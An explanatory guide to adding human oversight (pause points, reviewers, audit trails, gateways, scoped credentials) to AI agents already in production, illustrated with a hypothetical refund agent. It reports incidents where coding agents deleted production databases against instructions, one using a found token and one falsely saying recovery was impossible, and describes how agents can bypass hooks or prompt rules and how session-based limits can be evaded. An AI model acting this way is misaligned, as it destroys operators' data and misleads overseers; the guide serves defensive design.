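# Adding human oversight to AI agents already in production

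## What does adding oversight to a running agent involve?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, and uses the result to choose the next one. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, write code, reset passwords and pay refunds. Overseeing an agent means that a person can stop an action before it takes effect, and can find out afterwards what the agent did and who allowed it. Many organisations deployed agents without a reliable way to do either, and now have to add these controls while the agents keep running.

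Adding oversight to a running agent involves three controls. A pause point is a step where the agent stops and waits for a person's decision. A reviewer handover sends the waiting action, with the facts needed to judge it, to a named person who has the authority to decide. An audit trail is a record, protected against alteration, that lets someone later reconstruct what the agent did and what people decided about it. All three depend on how an agent turns an instruction into a change in the world.

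### From instruction to side effect

Suppose a hypothetical online shop has a refund agent that can look up an order, send a message, issue a refund, and change payout details (the account where the shop sends a customer's money). Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a refund agent would follow the same pattern.

The program around the model, often called the harness, first assembles a prompt: the standing instructions, a list of the tools, and a customer's complaint that a €35 parcel never came. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a request for outside software to do something. Here the model requests the order record. The harness looks it up, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then requests a €35 refund, and the harness passes the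 request to the payment service, which pays the customer. In the next round, the model requests a message to the customer, and the harness has it sent. Finally, the model returns a closing line with no tool call, which ends the run (one execution of the agent on one task). This run took three tool calls. Bolin notes that an agent like Codex could make hundreds in a single turn.

Looking up an order changes nothing, though it can expose data. The other three tools have side effects, meaning they change something outside the agent. For a refund, the model only produces text, which ordinary software turns into a payment. There is always an interval before the payment, however short, when the refund is only a request. A preventive control has to intercept the request during that interval, whether in the harness, in the tool or in front of the payment service.

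The harness accesses the payment service with a credential, typically a secret key or token. If the key permits refunds, the refund goes through, whether the customer is honest, the model has misread the order, or a fraudster has hidden instructions in the complaint. Suppose the shop's standing instructions cap refunds at €200. That cap is only text in a prompt, so if the key has no cap of its own, a request for €2,000 will clear. For this reason, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises setting security limits outside the agent. Agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules", according to its Reimagine 2026 report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026).

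The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, states more generally that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. One of its scenarios involves agents similar to the refund agent. An organisation lets an agent triage support tickets, adds a third-party scheduling component without a proper review, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions when it should check each request, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out giving an agent a tool for changing payout details.

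### Approval before, review after

A person can approve an agent's action before it happens or review it afterwards. Approval beforehand can prevent a loss, but it makes every honest customer wait. Review afterwards doesn't delay the customer, but the action has already taken effect, so the value of the review depends on whether anybody can undo the action. The shop can write off a wrong refund of €35, but it can't unsend a message. If the agent changes payout details on Monday evening and the shop's nightly payments go out as usual, the reviewer sees the change on Tuesday morning, after the money has gone to the new account.

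Many systems mix the two. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of the software that developers build around models, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe an escalation trigger. The agent runs by itself until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, then halts and asks for a person. A rule that holds every refund above €200 would be one such trigger. Software can read an amount or a tool's name directly from the request, so those signs are easier to rely on than a model's confidence, which has to be estimated. Zhou and colleagues treat the degree of autonomy as a setting of the harness, adjustable for each tool and task. The shop can therefore add oversight later by changing that setting, without replacing the model.

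An agent that pauses for human review will stall unless the decision is handed to someone. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, argues that a company has to name a specific person and let that person object without penalty, because otherwise nobody will. In the same article, the analyst Fern Halper asks whether the reviewer reasons about the case or just looks at the output and clicks. These are practitioners' opinions, but they suggest a usable test, which is whether the company can say who refuses a refund at eleven at night and what happens to that person if the refusal turns out to be wrong.

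Most developers already have part of an audit trail in the logs they keep for debugging. Zhou and colleagues describe fuller logging that covers every model call, tool call, memory read or write, and decision branch, with traces that tie each action to what led up to it. An audit trail also has to be protected from the agent. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its file permissions allow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that logs can look legitimate because the actions in them ran under a trusted agent's identity. A trail that records only the agent's name won't show who requested the action.

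### Why adding the controls late is different

The AWS report, which draws on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations, recommends starting an agent under human approval and giving it more freedom once it has proved reliable. An organisation that adds oversight late is instead taking back some of the freedom from an agent that has had full freedom for months.

The shop adds oversight while runs are in progress. An agent's record of what it has done so far is in its prompt, which grows during the run. If the shop stops a run after the refund but before the message, the customer gets money and no explanation. If somebody then restarts the run from the beginning, the customer may get the money twice. Codex lets the rules change mid-conversation. Bolin explains that when the approval mode changes, the harness appends a message with the new permissions and leaves the earlier messages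 alone, which avoids reprocessing the whole prompt. The new message informs the model of the change but doesn't affect tool calls that have already gone out.

Removing an agent's access is harder than withholding it from the start. A designer can grant permissions one at a time, but whoever comes later has to find out what access the agent has and remove some of it without breaking undocumented tasks. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports on a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran for the vendor Cequence Security. Of the respondents, 32.7% gave agents only the access their task required, 38.1% gave broad standing access and reviewed it periodically, 7.9% gave broad access and rarely or never reviewed it, and nearly 11% gave the agent the full permissions of whoever deployed it. Only 34.2% checked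 an agent's authorisation at the moment it tried to act. A pause point is a check at that moment, so most of these organisations would have to build one from scratch.

Other systems will already depend on the agent's speed. The agencies describe a procurement agent whose outputs other agents gradually come to rely on, implicitly trusting its actions. At the shop, a web page might wait ten seconds for a refund confirmation and then show an error, so a three-minute review would break it. Or the customer emails might promise the money within the hour, and an overnight wait for review would break that promise.

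Adding oversight also requires deciding who will review the agent's actions. In the EMA survey, chief information or technology officers approved 54.5% of agent deployments and security chiefs approved 15.8%, but none of these executives will review individual refund requests. A survey by OneTrust, a vendor of governance software, suggests that responsibility stays vague after launch. Only 5% of respondents said that coordination and accountability were defined across the whole life of an AI system, according to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved*. Reviewers also have to be quick. The AWS interviewees described teams that stopped asking for permission when approval for a two-week experiment took a month.

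Deloitte argues that retrofitting oversight is likely to be slower and costlier than designing it in. The firm sells advice and gives no cost figures for either route, but the difficulties above make the claim plausible. One advantage of retrofitting is that the shop can consult months of real refunds in its payment ledger, even if the agent itself kept no record, whereas a designer has to guess which actions will be common and which will go wrong.

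### How common the gap is

The EMA survey, published in August 2026, comes closest to measuring how many organizations lack these controls. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 47% of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, and just over 46% could not easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. Only 32.2% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Another 8% would notice at a scheduled review and 4% only after measurable damage, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*.

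I'd be wrong to take these at face value, and so would a buyer.

Cequence sells protection for software interfaces and agents, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. All the organisations were deploying or evaluating agents, so some may have had none in production. With 202 responses, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way even if the sample were random.

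The 47% inventory figure is also less clear-cut than it looks, because EMA counts manual lists as unreliable. SecurityInfoWatch reports that 53% had an automated central inventory, 18% had a manual one and 28.2% had only partial visibility. A firm with eight agents and a well-kept spreadsheet would therefore count as a failure, though a spreadsheet is harder to defend for the nearly 40% of respondents who ran more than 20 agents. The survey's most quoted number is that 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. TechInformed breaks this into 29% with measurable impact and 36% with a near miss that somebody caught in time. Just over a third knew of no such action, but a firm that can't reconstruct what its agents did could have missed one.

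Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a much larger survey that covers approval, in which the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Depending on the type of AI, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine human checks or complete a process without a person's sign-off. Some 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

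The survey was sponsored by Avanade, according to Veja's *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?*, and Avanade is a technology consultancy with an interest in companies feeling behind. The respondents were managers describing their own teams. They answered about five categories of AI, including predictive analytics and robotic process automation, so the results don't describe agents alone. The headline range also combines AI that acts within defined rules, which can be sensible, with AI that completes defined processes without routine human approval. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* reports that 19% gave generative AI this second, greater freedom, well below "more than half", while 29% required explicit approval before it acted.

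Similarly, 40% of respondents to OneTrust's survey said their organisations encouraged agents while controls were still developing. But OneTrust, Avanade and Cequence all sell some form of remedy, and all three surveys recorded what people believed about their systems without testing the systems. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Respondents may also overestimate their own controls. In the EMA survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% had actually limited it. The gap seems common among large firms, but these surveys don't support a precise figure for it.

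### The refund agent's day

The invented shop needs figures for its controls to be worth calculating. These are illustrative round numbers, and no company reported them.

| Action | Number per day |
|---|---|
| Refund under €50 | 900 |
| Refund from €50 to €200 | 240 |
| Refund above €200 | 60 |
| Change of payout details | 10 |

That makes 1,200 refunds a day, three quarters of them under €50 and one in twenty above €200. A review takes three minutes on average, and refunds come in every 72 seconds if they are spread evenly around the clock, so one person reviewing them all would fall behind within minutes. The ten payout changes are easy to overlook in the table. They have no amount, so a rule based on refund size would never catch them, and a single wrong one can misdirect every later payment to that customer.

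## Where in a live system can a control be attached?

A refund request passes through several pieces of software between the model and the customer's bank account, and a company can put a control at any of them. The five possible places are the agent's instructions, hooks in the framework that runs the agent's loop, a gateway (a separate service between agents and their tools), the credentials and interface of the target system (here, the payment service), and the machine and network the agent runs on. They differ in how much information is available there, whether software can refuse or hold an action, and which actions can bypass them. For an agent already in production, it also matters whether adding the control requires changing the agent's code.

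### The agent's instructions

The quickest change is to add a sentence to the prompt, for example that refunds above €200 need a manager's approval. This requires no code changes, and the sentence can cover things that are hard to express as a rule, such as a complaint that sounds copied from a template. But like the €200 cap in the shop's standing instructions, it can't block an action. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an instruction makes some sequences of actions less likely but rules none of them out.

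In July 2025, the agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it, deleted data from a production database while working in development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). Most of the other details come from the customer, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr. He says he had declared a code freeze, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. He also says the agent told him recovery was impossible, after which he recovered the data. The agent's much-quoted explanation that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generated it after the event.

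A better explanation in SaaStr's account is that development and the live app shared a single database, so the agent could write to live records regardless of what Lemkin told it. Masad promised to separate development from the live app.

### Hooks in the agent framework

Developers often build a harness on a framework such as LangChain or LangGraph, which supplies the loop. A hook is a function that the framework calls at a fixed point in the loop, for instance just before each tool call. A hook has access to more information than a control anywhere else outside the model, because it can read the whole prompt, the earlier results and the proposed action. At the shop, it could compare a requested refund of €180 with the €35 order that the agent just looked up. It can block the call or hold it until a person decides.

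Adding a hook requires a code change in every agent. A company with twenty agents on three frameworks has to write the hook three times and redeploy all twenty. If it rents an agent from a supplier that exposes only logs, it can't add a hook and can only review that agent's actions afterwards.

A hook also runs inside the agent's own process, so an agent that can write and run code could bypass the hook on the official email tool by writing its own function to send email. Kaptein and colleagues therefore distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the checker and could skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can execute without the check. The distinction can be hard to apply, even to their own example, a policy engine developed by Kyvvu, the company where all three work. Agents call the engine before each step, but this is enforcement only if an agent that skips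 the call can't act. The refund agent has four fixed tools and can't run code, so a hook suits it better than it would suit a coding agent.

### A gateway between the agent and its tools

A gateway moves the check out of the agent's process. Amazon's AgentCore Policy, generally available since 3 March 2026 (AWS News Feed, 2026), works this way. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* uses a refund tool as its example.

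The company registers the refund tool with the gateway and gives the agent the gateway's address. An administrator then writes a policy in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for permissions. The tutorial's policy permits refunds below $1,000. When the agent requests a refund of $500, the gateway intercepts the request before it reaches the refund software, and the policy engine checks the caller, the tool and the amount against the written policies. The policy permits this request, so the gateway passes it on and the refund goes out. The engine denies any request that no policy permits, so it denies a $2,000 refund even without a specific rule against it. The gateway logs both decisions.

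A forbid overrides any permit. If the shop forbids changes to payout details, a colleague who later writes a broad permit for all four tools won't accidentally re-enable those changes. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses the same precedence for emergencies, when a single unconditional forbid disables every tool call through the gateway.

AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes that an engine with no policies denies everything, so a team that turns on enforcement before writing its permits will stop its working agent. AWS also offers a log-only mode, which records decisions without applying them. The agent's code needs little change, mainly the new address for its tools.

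The gateway has less information than a hook. In the tutorial, the amount is the only field in the refund request, so a $500 refund for a $35 parcel goes through. Adding the order's price to the request wouldn't help much, because the model would supply that number too. The gateway can also only allow or refuse a request, so holding a refund for a person's decision requires another mechanism. AWS describes enforcement as covering the tool traffic routed through the gateway, so an agent that still has the old payment key can call the payment service directly without any policy applying.

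### Credentials and the target system's own interface

Every refund reaches the payment service, whether an agent, a script or an employee sent it. The service can refuse a request because the key lacks permission, or hold it by scheduling the change for later. The agent's code doesn't change, though the agent may need a key with fewer permissions. The service lacks context, since it receives an amount and an account but not the complaint that led to the refund. It also can't control what the agent does in other systems.

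The outcome of the PocketOS incident depended on the controls at this place. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the Cursor coding agent, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. The database was hosted on Railway, a cloud provider. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token for the whole Railway account on the user's machine and sent a delete command straight to Railway's programming interface, or API. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but this older API route carried them out at once.

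Railway already delayed deletions made from its dashboard. Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains that destructive changes made there also required an administrator and, if the user had set it up, a second login factor. The code in that post deletes immediately unless the request asks for a delay, so whether the same deletion could be undone depended on whether it came through the dashboard or the API. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API as well, which protects against a careless script as much as against an agent.

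The customer's account of how much was lost differs from Railway's. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in a post copied on Readwise that the backups were deleted with the database and that the latest one he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the customer now has all the data back. Crane confirmed on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reports, but The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says a three-month gap remained. Both sides agree that the API deleted the data immediately and that a recovery followed. I wouldn't assume the recovery was complete based only on Railway's account.

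Sources also disagree about the token. A legal commentary on Mondaq says that Railway gave every token full permissions. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that already existed, but concedes that the token creation process made the broadest kind the easiest to get. In both accounts, the token could do far more than the work required.

Controls elsewhere would have had mixed results. Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but they didn't stop the agent. A gateway in front of Railway's official tools would never have received the command. A hook that held every shell command for approval might have caught it, but the reviewer would have seen only a volume identifier of letters and digits, with nothing to show that it referred to the live database. A token limited to the test environment would have blocked the command. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer server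 for agents, which issues short-lived tokens and offers only predefined tools, so that an agent can't "go rogue". That protection applies only to agents that use the server, and this one used a token it had found in a file.

The refund shop could use the same delay for its ten daily changes of payout details. If the payment service waited 48 hours before using a new account, a reviewer who saw Monday evening's change on Tuesday morning could still cancel it. Monday night's payments would have gone to the old account.

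### The execution environment and network

The last place is the machine the agent runs on. An administrator decides which files the agent can read, which programs it can start and which network addresses it can reach. The agent can't pick up a token that isn't on its machine. A firewall that lets the refund agent connect only to the model provider and the gateway makes an old payment key useless from that machine. None of this normally requires a change to the agent's code, although the agent may fail if it depended on an undocumented connection.

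Controls on the network or the machine are blunt. Network traffic is usually encrypted, so a firewall can detect that the agent is contacting the payment service but can't distinguish a refund of €20 from one of €2,000. Suspending the machine would hold an action, but also everything else in progress on it. The shop's firewall also has no effect on any of the agent's work that runs on a supplier's servers.

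Replit mostly applied its fix at this point in the system. It first separated the development and live databases in a beta and planned to extend the change to all users within weeks, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. In the current design, which Replit documents, the workspace and the published app use the same variable name for their database connection, but with different values. A delete command the agent runs in the workspace therefore reaches the development database. For most apps, the agent can still view live data through a read-only copy.

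The agent's changes can still reach the live database by one route. When the user publishes the app, Replit updates the production database with any changes the agent made to the development database's structure, such as removing a column. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user's approval, so the separation includes a pause point at publication. It covers only databases that Replit manages, so a user who has connected another live database has to protect that one separately. The separation also doesn't enforce a code freeze, which SaaStr still regards as an unsolved problem.

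### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

Wherever a company puts its check, judging each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several. Cedar considers one request at a time and gives the same answer to the same request, whatever happened before it (InfoQ, 2026). That makes the rules easy to audit. But if the shop permits refunds up to €200, ten refunds of €195 to one customer will all pass, for a total of €1,950. The agent could also change a customer's payout details and then issue a refund of €180. Both actions are permitted, but together they can send the money to a fraudster.

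Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for rules that take history into account. A policy is a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity and whatever the organisation has registered about it. P is the list of steps completed so far in the run, s is the action the agent proposes next, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that carrying out s would violate the policy. The same inputs must give the same output, so an auditor can reproduce the decision.

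If P contains a change of payout details and s is a refund to the same customer, a policy against that combination returns 1, however small the refund. An ordinary permission is a special case of such a policy that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The tutorial's Cedar rule also uses the amount.

A policy engine combines all the policies' results into one score, v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, the probability of at least one violation. Two policies that return 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The engine then lets the action pass, steers the run (for example by pausing for a person) or blocks the action and ends the run, depending on thresholds that the organisation chooses. The aim is to get as much useful work as possible from the agents while keeping expected violations within a fixed limit, because an engine that only minimised violations would block everything.

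Multiplying in this way treats the policies as independent, so five policies that each return 0.1 produce a score of 0.41 even if all five react to the same fact. The values the policies return are also not real probabilities yet. Kyvvu's engine treats them as severity scores because nobody has enough labelled runs to calibrate them, and the paper reports no experiments. These problems may matter little in practice, because Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be yes-or-no rules, which always produce a score of 0 or 1. The lasting part of the proposal is its list of inputs, which a company can use to see what information its check needs.

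Amazon added a narrower version in August 2026 with Dogwood, a policy language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier actions. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that forbids transfers once their sum over five minutes reaches 3,000. If each transfer is 1,000, the engine allows the first two and refuses the third, because the sum includes the current request. A similar rule at the shop, set just above €200, would refuse the second refund of €195.

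But the history covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session begins a new count. If the shop gives each run its own session, a fraudster who files ten separate complaints gets a new limit each time. The history also goes back only 24 hours. A cap per customer therefore belongs in the payment service, whose ledger contains every refund from every run. Adding or updating one of these policies in a live system also ends the sessions in progress, and approvals recorded in them don't carry over.

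### Does approval count as governance?

Kaptein and colleagues claim that human approval is an action a policy invokes, not governance in itself. They argue that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, that a violation may have happened before the run reaches the approval step, and that an attacker can steer an agent there through innocent-looking actions.

Amazon's examples mostly support the paper. One policy permits a sale of shares only if an approval from the past hour matches the stock and the number of shares. Without those conditions, approval to sell ten shares would also permit a sale of ten thousand. The paper's sample policy has this weakness. It blocks an external action if the run contains no approval step, so, as written, one approval would cover every later external action.

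Another Amazon policy makes each approval good for one transfer, but the "approval" in that example is a balance lookup. The engine can check that an event occurred, but not whether a person considered the request, and its counting rule can't verify that two approvals came from different people. The shop would have to build an approval tool that asks a reviewer and returns the answer, and make sure the agent can't produce an approval any other way.

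The claim is also partly true by definition, because "always ask" is a policy too. If the owner of a shop with five refunds a day approved each one by hand, the policy would fit on one line, and the owner's judgement would provide nearly all the control. No fixed rule can decide whether to believe a customer who says that a parcel never came, and the paper acknowledges that people exercise judgement which no policy function can replicate. The paper's conclusion also suits a company that develops policy engines.

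I'd keep the claim as design advice. A company that adds an approval button still has to decide which of its 1,200 daily refunds need approval and exactly what each approval permits.

### The five places compared

| Place | Information available | Can it refuse or hold? | Change to agent code | Actions that never pass through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | Everything the model reads | Neither | None | All actions |
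| Framework hooks | The run so far and the proposed action | Both | Yes, in every agent | Actions by code that the agent writes and runs itself |
| Gateway | Caller, tool and arguments; with Dogwood, earlier calls in the session | Refuse; holding needs an added approval tool | Small, mainly the tools' address | Direct calls to the target system |
| Credentials and target system | Every request to that system, without the run behind it | Refuse; hold if the system supports a delay | None, though perhaps a new key | Actions in other systems |
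| Execution environment and network | Files, programs and network destinations | Refuse; holding stops everything on the machine | Usually none | Actions on a supplier's servers |

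## In what order should the controls go in?

A company can't add every control at once, and some controls don't work until others are in place. The shop can't cut off the refund agent's key without knowing which key the agent uses. If a reviewer refuses a refund and nothing records the refusal, nobody can later show that the review took place. Dependencies like these determine most of the order. Where they leave a choice, the shop has to estimate what losses the agent could cause before each control is in place.

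### A sequence for the refund agent

A company should first list its agents, recording the keys each one holds and a named owner, because every later step requires knowing what to restrict and whom to ask. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping such a registry, periodically comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't on it. A company adding oversight late should wait before denying access, because its first list will omit some programs that customers depend on.

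Abandoned projects belong on the list too. Infosecurity Magazine reports from the EMA survey that companies had shelved or dropped about 30% of their agent pilots, and that many of these had received credentials and production access but had never been cleaned up. The list should also show which agents share a key. Only 54.5% of respondents required and enforced a unique identity for every agent. If the refund agent shares its key with the program that runs the nightly payments, revoking the key stops both.

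A stop switch and narrower credentials come next. They limit losses while the shop builds the other controls, and the switch lets it halt the agent if a later step goes wrong. The payment ledger shows what the agent has used its key for, so the shop can start by removing powers the agent has never used, such as paying suppliers. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that rules applied while an agent runs work best once the organisation has narrowed the range of possible actions. His example is a rule that a purchasing agent may order only from approved vendors, which is much easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials. Koch ran no experiments, but his reasoning applies to the shop, which needs no rule against payments that the agent's key doesn't allow.

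An audit trail takes longer to build and prevents no loss by itself, so it follows containment. It has to come before the rules, because a rule in log-only mode produces nothing except a record. Koch's notation for a control makes the dependency visible:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here a is whoever acts, x is the kind of action, r is the thing it affects, and φ is the condition under which the rule applies. δ is the decision to allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or only log the action, ε is the evidence the control produces, and o is the accountable owner. In a rule about payout details, a is the refund agent, x is a change of details, r is the customer's payout account, and φ is "always". The shop can't fill in o without an inventory or ε without an audit trail. Once it has both, it can run the rule with δ set to "log only", then change only δ, first to "deny" and later to "escalate" when reviewers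 are available.

Enforcement starts with the least reversible actions and with flat refusals, which need no reviewer. If the agent can no longer change payout details, ten customers a day have to go to support staff. A badly written rule on payout changes would inconvenience only those ten people, while one on refunds could affect 1,200. The shop also shouldn't wait for the log-only trial to catch a wrong payout change before enforcing the rule. If 0.5% of changes are wrong, ten changes a day produce one error every 20 days on average, so a two-week trial has about an even chance of containing none. The trial is still useful for finding legitimate work that the rule would block.

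Approvals come later because they depend on nearly all the earlier controls. The hold on pending actions has to work, the agent must have no other credential that lets it bypass the hold, the audit trail has to record who made each decision, and someone has to be on duty. Once reviewers have built up a record of decisions, the team can switch from reviewing every action to reviewing a random sample for the types that rarely go wrong.

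Each step should produce evidence before the next one begins. The tests below are proposals, not an official standard.

| Step | Move on when |
|---|---|
| Inventory and named owner | Every key that called the payment service in the past 90 days matches a listed agent, program or employee, and each owner has confirmed the entry |
| Stop switch and narrower credentials | Someone other than the developer has stopped the agent in a rehearsal, the payment service refuses the old key, and the new key has handled a normal week's work |
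| Audit trail | The trail and the payment ledger agree on a full day's refunds, and an outsider can reconstruct ten of them picked at random |
| Rules in log-only mode | A person has checked a sample of the actions each rule would have stopped, and the owner accepts the number of honest ones among them |
| Enforcement on the least reversible actions | Refusals run at about the rate the trial predicted, and no payout changes reach the payment service by another route |
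| Approvals with staffed reviewers | The queue clears within the promised time at night and at weekends, and reviewers catch most of the test errors planted among their cases |
| Sampled review and relaxation | A random sample puts an action's error rate below the owner's limit; full review returns if the rate rises |

The planted errors test whether reviewers are checking the agent's work, since a reviewer who approves everything in five seconds also clears the queue. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. Relaxing the controls requires a larger sample than most people would guess. If 300 randomly chosen refunds contain no errors, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%.

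### Which actions should reviewers approve first?

The shop will have fewer reviewers than it would like, so it should spend their time where an hour averts the largest loss:

loss averted per hour = reviews per hour × error rate × loss per error × share of errors caught

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each case handles 20 an hour. Suppose that 0.5% of payout changes and 1% of refunds are wrong and, for now, that reviewers catch every error. The losses in the table are also assumptions.

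| Action | Loss per error | Loss averted per reviewer-hour | Reviewer-hours per day | Loss averted per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of payout details | €2,000 | €200 | 0.5 | €100 |
| Refund above €200 | €300 | €60 | 3 | €180 |
| Refund from €50 to €200 | €100 | €20 | 12 | €240 |
| Refund under €50 | €25 | €5 | 45 | €225 |

The agent's errors cost €745 a day. Small refunds lose more per day than large ones, but the losses are spread over 900 cases, which would take 45 hours to review. Reviewing only payout changes and refunds above €200 takes three and a half hours and prevents €280 of the losses, or 38%. If a reviewer costs €30 an hour, reviewing refunds from €50 to €200 would cost €360 a day to save €240. The shop would do better to control these refunds with automatic limits, such as a cap per customer.

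Fairly large mistakes in the inputs would not change the ranking. With perfect reviewers, payout changes stay first unless their own error rate is below 0.15%, less than a third of the assumed figure.

Real reviewers miss errors. If they catch half of them in every category, all four hourly figures halve and the order stays the same, although reviewing large refunds then averts only €30 an hour, which barely covers the cost of the reviewer. The order can change when some errors are harder to spot than others. A wrong refund of €300 often stands out next to the order price, but with a fraudulent payout change the reviewer may see only a new account number and a polite request. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong large refunds but only 20% of wrong payout changes, the figures become €48 and €40, and large refunds move to first. Payout changes lose first place once the catch rate for them falls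 below 30% of the rate for large refunds.

A slower review might restore the original order. Suppose the reviewer phones the customer on the number already on file, which takes ten minutes and catches 90% of wrong payout changes. The reviewer would then handle six cases an hour but prevent €54 in losses an hour. The calls would take 100 minutes a day. The problem behind the €40 figure is that the reviewer lacks the facts to judge payout changes, so the figure isn't a reason to give them less attention.

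Reviewers also refuse honest requests. If they wrongly refuse 1% of refunds under €50, and each mistake costs the shop €25 in complaints and lost business, these mistakes cost about 25 cents per review. A perfect review of a small refund would save the same amount, so the benefit disappears even before the shop pays the reviewer.

### The case for other orders

Some engineers would record first and restrict later, because they think a company shouldn't restrict what it doesn't understand. Recording doesn't block any customers. It shows which permissions the agent uses, so later restrictions break less, and it gives the company a baseline for noticing any breakage. A company also can't record the agent's activity after the fact. Recording first is the better order when individual errors do little harm and can be reversed, when the agent's work leaves no other record, or when the agent belongs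 to a supplier that exposes only its logs.

Starting with recording is a poor fit for the refund agent, because its payments are already in the ledger and its payout changes lose €100 a day. If the shop spends four weeks on recording before it withdraws the payout tool, the delay costs about €2,800, assuming support staff would have made none of the same errors.

A strict containment-first order restricts keys before taking an inventory. A restriction on the key works whatever prompted the bad request, and it needs no reviewer. The EMA survey's report recommended building automated detection and containment before expanding deployments, though a security vendor commissioned the survey. This order is better when someone is already exploiting the agent, or when a key can do far more than the work requires, as in the PocketOS deletion. The drawback is that nobody knows what else the restriction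 will break. The sequence above is already close to containment first, because a basic inventory should take days, not months. If the shop finds a plainly dangerous key on the first morning, it should restrict that key before finishing the list.

If approvals go in first, nobody has to write a policy beforehand. A person can judge a strange request on the first day, and the shop can later derive rules from these decisions. This works when the actions are few and serious and qualified staff are already available. The shop's ten payout changes fit that description, since a quick review of all ten takes half an hour. The shop could reasonably introduce those approvals early and record the decisions in a shared spreadsheet until the audit trail exists. Reviewing all refunds this way would take 60 hours a day. Approvals also give false comfort if the agent still has a key that bypasses the reviewer.

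A company with several agents also has to choose between finishing one agent at a time and adding one control to all of them. Suppose it has five equally risky agents, and a single team needs one week to contain each agent and four more to add its remaining controls. If the team finishes each agent before starting the next, the fifth runs uncontained until week 21. If the team contains all five first, it reaches the fifth in week 5, but the first agent gets its full set of controls in week 9 instead of week 5.

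The inventory, stop switches and credentials are best set up across all agents together, because the work is similar for each agent and one neglected agent can give an attacker a route to the others. Rules and approvals depend on what each agent does, so the team should finish them on one agent and learn from it before starting the next. If one agent carries nearly all the risk, for example because the others can only search documents, the company should finish all the controls on that agent first.

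### When the agent should stop first

Sometimes the company should stop the agent before adding any controls. If the shop stopped its agent, staff would have to handle 1,200 refunds a day by hand. At three minutes each and €30 an hour, that would take 60 hours and cost €1,800 a day. The agent's ordinary errors cost only €745 a day, so they don't justify a stop.

Now suppose the shop learns from the inventory that the agent's key can transfer any amount out of its main account, which holds €500,000. If the shop estimates a 1% daily chance that someone will exploit this, the expected loss is €5,000 a day, and the shop should stop the agent until someone has replaced the key. Once the cost of ordinary errors is included, keeping the agent running is cheaper only if the daily chance is below about 0.2%. The shop can't estimate a probability that precisely. It should also give a loss that would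 close the business more weight than its expected value.

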